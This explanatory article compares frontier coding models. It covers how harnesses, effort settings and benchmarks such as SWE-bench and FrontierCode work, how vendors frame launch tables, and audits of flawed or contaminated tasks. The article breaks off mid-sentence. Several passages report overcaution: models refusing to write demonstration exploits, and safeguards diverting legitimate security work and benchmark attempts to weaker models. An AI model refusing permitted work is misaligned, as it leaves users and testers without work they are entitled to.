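# Which frontier coding model is best: rival claims by AI companies and how to judge them

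## What is being compared, and who does the comparing

A coding model is an AI system that writes and repairs computer programs. The leading ones at the end of 2026 are large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and code and generate both on request. Most of them also draft contracts, read charts and do mathematics. Coding is one of several uses their makers advertise, and one of the most closely watched. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models at a given moment.

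Several companies sell frontier coding models. They release new ones every few weeks, and each company tends to call its newest the best. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* presented "the most capable agentic coding model to date". In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced "the best model for software engineering to date". In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* claimed "a new bar in coding and the sciences". These claims are hard to judge without knowing what each company ran, on which tasks, and what it counted as success.

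### One bug, from request to patch

SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, once had a bug in kernS, a function that turns typed expressions into mathematical objects. The function crashed when a user typed (2*x)/(x-1), because it tried to read a variable before setting it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the bug report. Suppose a developer gives the same bug to an AI system today.

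The developer types a sentence or two into a program such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This program is the harness, which some writers call a scaffold. It is mostly conventional software, and it sits between the developer's files and the model. It adds standing instructions to the developer's request, along with a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and for running commands. Then it sends all of this to the model, which usually runs in a remote data centre.

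The model is the trained system itself. It only produces output, so it cannot open a file. Its first output here would probably be a tool request to search the repository (the project's folder of code, with its history) for the name kernS. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The next output is a request for the file, and a later one contains a changed line. The harness makes the edit, runs the project's tests and returns any error messages. This continues until the model's output contains no more tool requests or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The developer gets a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The model and harness together make up a coding agent.

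A long job produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness also has to select what the model sees. Many harnesses replace older text with a summary, which can omit why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental feature to Codex that keeps notes and leaves the earlier text searchable. Such differences between harnesses can affect results much more than differences between models. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in a well-known coding test with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

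The effort setting also affects the result. It governs how much computation goes into a model's "reasoning", the working notes it generates before and between tool requests. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had low, medium, high and max levels. High was the default, and Anthropic advised turning it down to medium where the model was overthinking, since the extra reasoning adds cost and delay on simple problems. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, so extra reasoning can add considerably to the bill. Simon Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, gave OpenAI's newest model his usual test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The same request to the same model cost 11.55 cents at high effort and 88.71 cents at max.

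### How a benchmark reuses old bugs

The kernS bug is now a test question in SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. Many later coding benchmarks use its design.

The builders start with a problem report that a project's maintainers have already resolved on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request, the package of changes that fixed the problem, is attached to the report. It contains the repaired code and tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The builders then return the repository to its state just before the repair, so that the bug returns, and sort the tests into two groups. The first group fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. For kernS, one such test checks that the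 function returns the right answer for (2*x)/(x-1). The second group passes both before and after the repair, and checks that a fix doesn't break code that already worked.

The agent under test receives the text of the report and the old code, but does not see the tests or the original repair. When it has finished, the grader applies its patch and runs both groups of tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Both groups are needed because a patch could make kernS return the expected answer for any input, which would satisfy the new test but break the function for other inputs. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and it is usually the percentage that a company quotes.

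The design is clever because the project's history supplies the answer key, and a machine can grade thousands of attempts without human judgment. But any flaws in the original reports and tests carry over to the benchmark, which is why OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks in 2024 and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The old repairs are also public, so a model's training data may include them.

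Some tasks do not come from old bugs. One in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, is to write a replacement for part of a Python library that analyses networks. A hidden check compares the replacement's answers with the original's, and a second check requires it to run at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions describe all of this. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which reprints the task, considers it a good test of raw ability but a poor representation of ordinary work, where people rarely write down everything they want.

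### What "best" can mean

Most claims to be the best coding model mean the highest pass rate on some benchmark. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it ignores the bill. Suppose one agent costs $2 an attempt and solves 40 tasks in 100, while another costs $3 and solves 75. The cheaper agent works out at $5 for each solved task and the dearer one at $4. (Failures also use up the time of whoever discovers them, which the arithmetic leaves out.)

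Coding agents with the same score can differ in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on 9 September that GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had tied at 62 on the firm's index of coding agents, but Astra cost $7.09 a task, about 40% less than Fable. The difference can be even larger between models from the same company. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the smaller of OpenAI's two November models scored within half a point of the larger on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

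Speed is a separate consideration. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) used Artificial Analysis' measurements of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the firm's general index. That index covers much more than coding. The model took 45 minutes per task on average, and more than four minutes to produce its first token. Such delays matter little for work left to run overnight, but they are a serious drawback for a programmer who wants a quick correction. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that is up to two and a half times faster at twice the price.

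A patch can pass every test and still be code that nobody would want. It might duplicate a function the project already has, ignore the project's conventions, or fix a bug in one place and leave the same bug nearby. FrontierCode is meant to measure this kind of quality. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours on every task. The score is a weighted total of the items on a marking scheme, but a patch that fails any "blocking" item gets zero. Version 2.0 raised these standards, and the models' scores spread further apart. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on version 1.1 and by almost 17 on version 2.0. Cognition also made the tasks larger and drew them from more projects, so stricter marking may not explain all of the change.

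For some users, the best model is whichever one will do their work at all. AI companies block or divert requests that might help an attacker, and these safeguards also catch legitimate work. Claude Fable 5.2 passes many cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, GPT-6 Astra reviewed and patched code but refused to write a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw was real. A security engineer could sensibly rank the two models differently from someone who builds online shops.

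The last factor is how well a model fits the tools and rules a team already has. A bank may buy only through a particular cloud provider, or may need a seller that keeps no copy of its data. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days, with exceptions for some business customers. Such requirements can settle the choice before anyone looks at pass rates, which don't measure them.

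In practice, different models can be best in these different senses, as the sellers' own advice shows. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its most capable generally available model for technical work, but recommends that customers start with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. OpenAI reports that many of its employees use the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol by default. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major releases on his blog, thinks in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using for long or difficult jobs. If he is right, which model is best depends on the job.

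### The sellers and the testers

Anthropic and OpenAI now each offer a heavy model for hard problems and a lighter one for daily use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable has the strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in security and biomedical research must apply for Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Astra and Fable 5.2 cost the same, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

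The other large American sellers are Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The best-known Chinese developers generally publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models independently. The table gives recent versions, with a date for each because the list will go out of date.

| Seller | Recent models | Where and when they appear |
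|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, 9 November 2026; Cognition, 27 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Newsroom America, 17 November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon | Cognition, 27 October; Artificial Analysis, 18 November |
| Meta | Muse Wonder 1.0 | Cognition, 27 October |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Grok 4.7 | Cognition, 27 October |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Cognition, 27 October |
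| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Cognition, 27 October |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Artificial Analysis, 9 September |

The companies that sell the models run many of the comparisons themselves and publish the results on launch day. Outsiders do the rest. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, run many companies' models through the same tests. Academic groups build benchmarks such as SWE-bench and maintain public rankings. Some testers also work in the industry. Cognition, which runs FrontierCode, sells a coding agent called Devin, and one of its executives praises GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page. Voting sites show users two answers without naming the models and record which one they prefer. Individuals such as Willison and Mowshowitz try each release and write about what they find.

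### How often the lead changes hands

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Both companies claimed the highest score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with OpenAI reporting 77.3% at its "xhigh" effort setting. OpenAI's results table listed only its own models, and Anthropic's announcement named the older GPT-5.2 as runner-up on office work. A side-by-side test of the two new models had to come from a third party. That afternoon, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI believed it had finally pulled ahead.

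If so, it did not hold that position for long. OpenAI itself replaced its best model with GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one week after another Anthropic launch (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic reported that it scored highest among frontier models on the then-current version of FrontierCode, even at medium effort.

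The autumn was busier. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, 3 September, and Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* covered the launch under the slogan "Now in the AGI era". Six days later, Artificial Analysis published its verdict on coding agents, the tie with Fable 5.1. By 27 October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ranked first on FrontierCode 2.0, with GPT-6 Astra second. On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and reported a higher score on that benchmark than Opus 5.5's. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. It claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost, though on a test of multistep professional work, not of coding alone. The next day, Artificial Analysis wrote about Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

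A coding model may therefore rank first for only a week or two, and sometimes which one does depends on the test. Older models fall quickly in the rankings. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page, the model ranked second of 155 on Epoch's general capabilities index when it came out in February, and has since dropped to 37th of 240.

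## What companies publish when they launch a model

On launch day a company usually publishes a web page, a table of scores and a system card, which is a long technical report on how it tested the model. The table has columns for the new model, older models and rivals, and a row for each benchmark. The claim at the top of the page is short and rarely comes with conditions. Whether it is justified depends on the scores and on the footnotes, where the company explains how it ran each test.

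### GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, has a short section on coding. It opens with the unqualified claim that Astra is the best model for software engineering to date, followed by a customer's endorsement. The scores appear much further down the page, in six rows.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
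|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 55.8 | 19.1 | 37.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 53.4 | 53.5 | 50.9 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| OpenAI's in-house database migration tasks | 63.9 | – | 50.3 | 57.8 | – | 42.7 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | – | 61.2 | 65.1 |

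Astra leads three of the six rows. It is 2.1 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 0.3 ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on DeepSWE, though the 0.3-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Its widest lead, 6.1 points over Fable 5.1, is on OpenAI's own database tasks. Claude Fable 5 beats Astra on the other three rows, and Claude Opus 5 also beats Astra on two of them.

The rows support only a more modest claim than the sentence makes, that Astra is at or near the top on most of these tests and scores more than 20 points higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol on two of them. An outside calculation gave a similar result. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch AI, put Astra first on Epoch's general index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164.

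OpenAI deserves some credit for including results where Astra loses. Fable 5.1 was the newest Claude model, but it scores lower on three of the coding rows than Fable 5, the model it replaced. If OpenAI had left out the two Claude models other than Fable 5.1, Astra would have come first in all six rows. OpenAI included them, but its headline is true only if their scores are ignored.

Google's only column is for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September it cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, according to a price list in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, a VentureBeat article (Franzen, 2026). Astra launched at $10 and $50, about 13 times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly ties with Astra on DeepSWE but is almost 39 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so either row alone would give the wrong idea of how it compares.

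### Blank cells, effort and an added instruction

Three of the coding cells in OpenAI's table are blank. Fable 5.1's score on the Artificial Analysis index is probably missing because it wasn't available yet. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the model's release on 1 September, two days before OpenAI's launch, and Artificial Analysis published its comparison on 9 September. That comparison gave Fable 5.1 and Astra the same score, 62. OpenAI's table gives Astra 67.0 on version 1.4 of the index, so the 62 presumably comes from a different version and can't simply be used to fill the blank cell.

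The other two blanks are for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the database tasks. Only OpenAI could have supplied these numbers, because the tasks are its own. Opus 5, which tops the coding index, is missing from the row where Astra's lead is widest, and OpenAI gives no reason.

A score did exist for at least one blank elsewhere in the table. The table omits Fable 5.1's score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, while OpenAI's table keeps to the official settings. That is a sound reason to leave a cell empty, but OpenAI was less strict about the BenchCAD benchmark, where it printed Claude scores from runs with three modifications and added a note about them.

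Safeguards also explain some of the dashes in the tables. OpenAI left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. On two other tests, it filled Fable's cells with scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. A dash may mean that nobody ran the test, the model refused to take it, or the publisher didn't accept the result.

Below the table, OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This means that a model attempts the benchmark at several effort settings, and the table shows its best result. A good argument for this is that the highest setting doesn't always give the highest score. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reported that Opus 5 did slightly worse on two coding measures at max effort than one step below it, and cost more, so a table showing only max-effort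 results would have understated its best scores.

The rule has two drawbacks. OpenAI's table doesn't show which setting produced each score, so readers can't tell what a score costs or whether one setting would reproduce the whole column. Taking the best of several attempts also tends to inflate the score by chance. If a model's true pass rate is 50% at all five of its settings, and chance moves each measurement by about two points either way, the highest of the five will average a little over 52%. A rival run at only one setting doesn't get this increase.

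According to the last coding footnote, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction for FrontierCode. It told the model to avoid needless test files and unrelated cleanup, reuse existing utilities and follow the project's conventions, and ended with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." This is very close to what FrontierCode rewards. OpenAI says that Codex gives Astra a similar message in ordinary use and that nobody tuned the wording for the test. Both points are reasonable, and a Codex user might well prefer a score that reflects the product. But the footnote applies only to Astra's two scores, and nothing on the page suggests that the Claude or Gemini models got the same help. Even with the instruction, Astra finished just behind Fable 5 on both versions of the test.

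### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, describing it as "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Its table supports the coding claim better than OpenAI's table supported OpenAI's. Only two rows in Anthropic's table are about coding, and Fable 5.2 leads both. The selection below also includes the two rows on which it loses.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
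|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% (xhigh) | 41.1% (medium) | 42.8% | 45.5% | 32.4% (xhigh) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 53.9% | 41.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (office work, head-to-head rating) | 1785 | 1611 | 1569 | 1800 | 1669 |

The FrontierCode figures for Opus 5.5 and Astra match those Cognition had published on 27 October, so Anthropic did not understate its main rival's score.

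Anthropic says it shows each model at its highest available effort setting and labels any exception. The FrontierCode row has exceptions for Fable and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, found the likely reason for the Fable exception in the system card. At max effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it had at xhigh. The exception gives Fable the better of its two scores, which in practice is the same as following OpenAI's rule.

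Carbon's "medium" label is odder, because Artificial Analysis tested the model at a higher setting, "high". Medium may have been Carbon's best setting for this benchmark, or it may have been the only one with a result while the model was still in limited release. Anthropic's label doesn't include a reason, and without one, the eight-point gap between Fable and Carbon can't be treated as a comparison of the two at full strength.

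Franzen also counted 13 wins out of 15 score lines for the two new Claude models combined. But on three of those 13 lines (rediscovering known security flaws, designing proteins and a search test), the table has no score from any other company, so the runner-up is another Claude. On a fourth, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic warns in a note that each company's score comes from different tasks. Mythos 5.2, which ordinary customers can't use, has the winning score on the security and protein lines. These problems don't affect the two coding lines, but they are a good reason to ignore tallies of wins.

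### Google's claim for Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Carbon on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it "our strongest model with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". "Our strongest" compares Carbon only with Google's other models, while "state-of-the-art" also compares it with other companies' models, but only on security work and long tasks.

The narrow wording fits the FrontierCode results. Carbon scored 41.1%, well above the 26.3% that Cognition reported for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous flagship, but below Opus 5.5 and Astra, whose scores were public the day before Carbon launched. Google had a better case on broader measures. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Artificial Analysis ranked Carbon first on its general index with 59 points, ahead of Opus 5.5 (58) and Astra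 (57). He also noted that Carbon trailed several rivals on professional tasks.

Most developers could not check any of this, because Google at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity teams. Carbon became generally available on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), 13 days after Google published the scores and one day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. By then, Google had lost at least the coding comparison. A company can therefore get headlines for a first place well before most developers can use the model.

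### One model, two scores

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same models different scores on the same benchmark. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) charts OpenAI's scores, from its preview of GPT-5.6, beside Anthropic's, from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | about 81 to 83 |
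| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

All four models score higher in their own maker's figures, and the winner also depends on whose figures are used. GPT-5.5 beats Mythos 5 by 3.7 points in OpenAI's figures but loses by at least five points in Anthropic's.

R&D World attributes the difference to the harness. Anthropic ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple open-source harness, where GPT-5.5's lead over the Claude models narrows or disappears. This explanation is likely but incomplete, because the chart doesn't show which harness produced OpenAI's figures. The harness also can't be the only cause of variation, because the two GPT-5.5 figures in Anthropic's column differ even though both runs used mini-SWE-agent. The lower figure comes from a leaderboard run by Harbor and the higher one from Anthropic's own run.

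The two Claude models at the top of Anthropic's column add a complication of their own. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, yet Anthropic's figures put them 3.7 points apart. Fable's safeguards refused 20.9% of its attempts, and the weaker Opus 4.8 then took over. (Anthropic's 84.3 for Fable happens to equal OpenAI's 84.3 for Mythos, which makes the two easy to mix up.)

Both companies could have got these results without cheating, since each may have known better how to get the best out of its own model. But a reader who saw only one of the two documents would have thought the ranking was more settled than it was.

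Companies' figures sometimes nearly match. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page reports 52.3% from its own run and 51.8% from the public leaderboard. The three scores are less than a point apart, so there is much less reason to worry about who did the testing.

### What a publisher can choose

A company can make its launch table flattering without inventing anything, by choosing which benchmarks and versions to show, which rivals to include, and which effort setting and harness to use. It can also add its own tests and customer quotations.

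The choice of benchmark is the hardest one to notice, because a launch table doesn't show which tests were left out. When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September, the coding results Franzen listed included Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 Main and CursorBench 4.0. Seven weeks later, the launch table for Fable 5.2 had FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, and none of the earlier coding benchmarks carried over unchanged. This is partly because FrontierCode 2.0 did not exist in September. Anthropic also ran Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on the newer tests for comparison. But the November table doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 improved on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

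After 27 October, a company could also choose which of two versions of FrontierCode to report. According to Cognition's figures, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 trails GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on version 1.1 and by 18.5 points on version 2.0, so Meta would have good reason to quote the older version and OpenAI the newer one.

The easiest model for a new release to beat is usually the company's own previous one. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) compares the new model's score of 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with Sonnet 5's 10.3%. This helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but not which company to choose. The summary leaves out a comparison with a rival that Anthropic would have won, since OpenAI had reported 57.9% for Astra less than four weeks earlier. Anthropic presumably preferred the comparison with Sonnet 5 because it showed a larger gap.

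The one real advantage of in-house tests is that tasks kept private can't easily end up in a rival's training data. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the grading, or find out whether the company had those tasks in view while building the model. Some in-house results include a count. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts to cut loading times across a web app, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. Other results are closer to anecdotes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with helping the company's engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", but that passage doesn't mention how many they tried or whether another company's model could have done the same.

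### Praise from customers

Most launch pages also quote customers who had early access to the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, has 24 such quotations, all favourable. About two thirds compare Opus 5 with other Claude models, and none names a rival company's model. Three discuss results on FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench, and appear, from their wording, to come from the firms behind those benchmarks.

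Many of the quotations cite private tests. On OpenAI's page for Astra, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street reports "state-of-the-art performance on our internal coding benchmarks", which nobody outside Jane Street can examine. He also says Astra's code needs fewer rounds of revision before it is ready for production, which the launch table doesn't show. Fewer revisions could matter more to a working programmer than two points on Terminal-Bench.

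The quotations for Fable 5.2 are similar. Joe Haddad, an engineer at Vercel, told Anthropic that the model took a few days to finish projects that his team had spent weeks on with other models. Franzen points out that Anthropic selected these accounts, but he draws from them two things a team could measure for itself: how long a change takes to get through review, and how often a person has to redirect the agent.

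There's no reason to think that Haddad or Crepezzi was insincere, but the company decides who gets early access and which sentences to print, so readers can't tell how many testers saw no improvement. Two dozen happy customers would be impressive out of 25 but not out of 500.

### The case for self-reporting

Companies' own figures are still worth reading, despite all these ways to flatter a model. One reason is that there may be few other figures at launch. By then, the company has had the model for weeks or months and knows which settings and tools suit it.

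Outside testers can also face obstacles that the company doesn't. After Claude Fable 5 was released in June, several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate it, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The safeguards kept passing requests to a weaker model, and the testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the safeguards passed requests to the weaker model every time. Anthropic could also test Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and report results for both.

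The better launch documents also include details that help readers check the results. Anthropic's notes on its Opus 5.5 results include the margin of error on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2.6 points either way) and the effort settings, and identify the figures for OpenAI's models as reported by OpenAI. They also disclose that Anthropic left the model's safeguards on, which probably lowered its scores. The software firm Zapier ran AutomationBench itself during early access and counted every intervention by the safeguards as a failure.

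Companies do not always publish the figures that most favour their own models. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a test of scientific work, OpenAI reported a score of 64.6% for Astra in September. Anthropic's November table lists Astra at 68.1%, which makes Fable 5.2's lead smaller than it would be with OpenAI's figure. On AutomationBench, each company published a higher score for its competitor's model than the competitor did. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, as reproduced by Vellum, a software vendor, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 17.1%, while OpenAI's lists them at 18.1% and 17.4%.

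Companies sometimes publish results that weaken their own headline claims. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model at the top of its launch page, but the page's table includes version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, where Astra comes fourth of six. It scores 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which scores 65.7. In one of OpenAI's tests of writing attacks on browser flaws, Astra scores 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns held Sol back. Sol reached 11.5% with fewer such interruptions.

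## Audits of the benchmarks: are the tasks and the grading sound?

Every score in a launch table depends on the benchmark grading attempts correctly. A grader can fail a patch that works or pass one that doesn't, and a model can pass because it saw the answer during training. In 2026 several groups audited the most quoted coding benchmarks to see how often these problems occur. On the older benchmarks, they are common enough that a buyer can learn very little from a lead of a few points.

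### The tasks that models kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models were reaching the limit of their ability, or some of the remaining tasks were impossible to pass fairly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) investigated which explanation was correct.

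OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

The 59.4% is the flawed share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI picked those 138 because a model kept failing them, and a model is more likely to keep failing a task if its test is unfair. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If all of those were sound, the flawed share of the whole benchmark would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a few of the 362 may have flaws too.

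Even a 16.4% share of flawed tasks matters when comparing the highest-scoring models. A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. A gain of a point or two near that record might mean that a company's model had become better at programming, or only that it had become better at guessing what the tests require.

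In 49 of the tasks, the tests required some detail of the original repair. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. An agent that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check its fix. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. One SymPy task came from a pull request that repaired three separate problems, but the task description covers only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

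*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a later academic study, checked all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that were too strict. It had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests, and counted the tests as too strict only when both models flagged them. In an initial trial on 206 tasks whose tests had been classified as too strict or fine by earlier human audits or agent results, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fine ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

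One example involves Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, which crashed when a user submitted a date with an extremely large year. According to the bug report, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the function to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the values the user typed, as Django already does with other invalid dates, would be sensible but would fail the test.

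A flag is only a model's opinion, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed. That probably overstates the number of good patches, because loosening almost any test lets some bad ones through. When they had the tests loosened on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap is still wide enough to take seriously. Counting all the patches that passed on regrading would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the 30 leading entries on the leaderboard, so an entry could be five points behind another purely because the strict tests had lowered its score more.

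### Models that remembered the answers

OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to Django versions. The change was in the model's training data. Such contamination can let a model pass an unfair test by supplying the requirement missing from the description.

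To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the full details of the task, including the original repair, and could change its approach after each reply. A second model judged how much the replies revealed about the task beyond what the questions contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples by hand.

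All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the corrected line of code from only the task's ID.

This is good evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but much weaker evidence about how that affected their scores. OpenAI also reported signs that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it published examples rather than a rate for each model. The examples don't show how many points contamination added, or whether it helped Claude more than GPT. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other companies to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark where the same test had found fewer and milder cases of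 contamination.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS*, a 2026 conference paper, built stricter tests for SWE-bench tasks and found that about one in five accepted solutions was wrong. According to Aggarwal and Hu's summary of the paper, all 30 leading entries changed rank under the stricter tests.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers whether they would accept patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 of the 500 tasks, and decided whether they would merge each one or request changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI. The AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest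 of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

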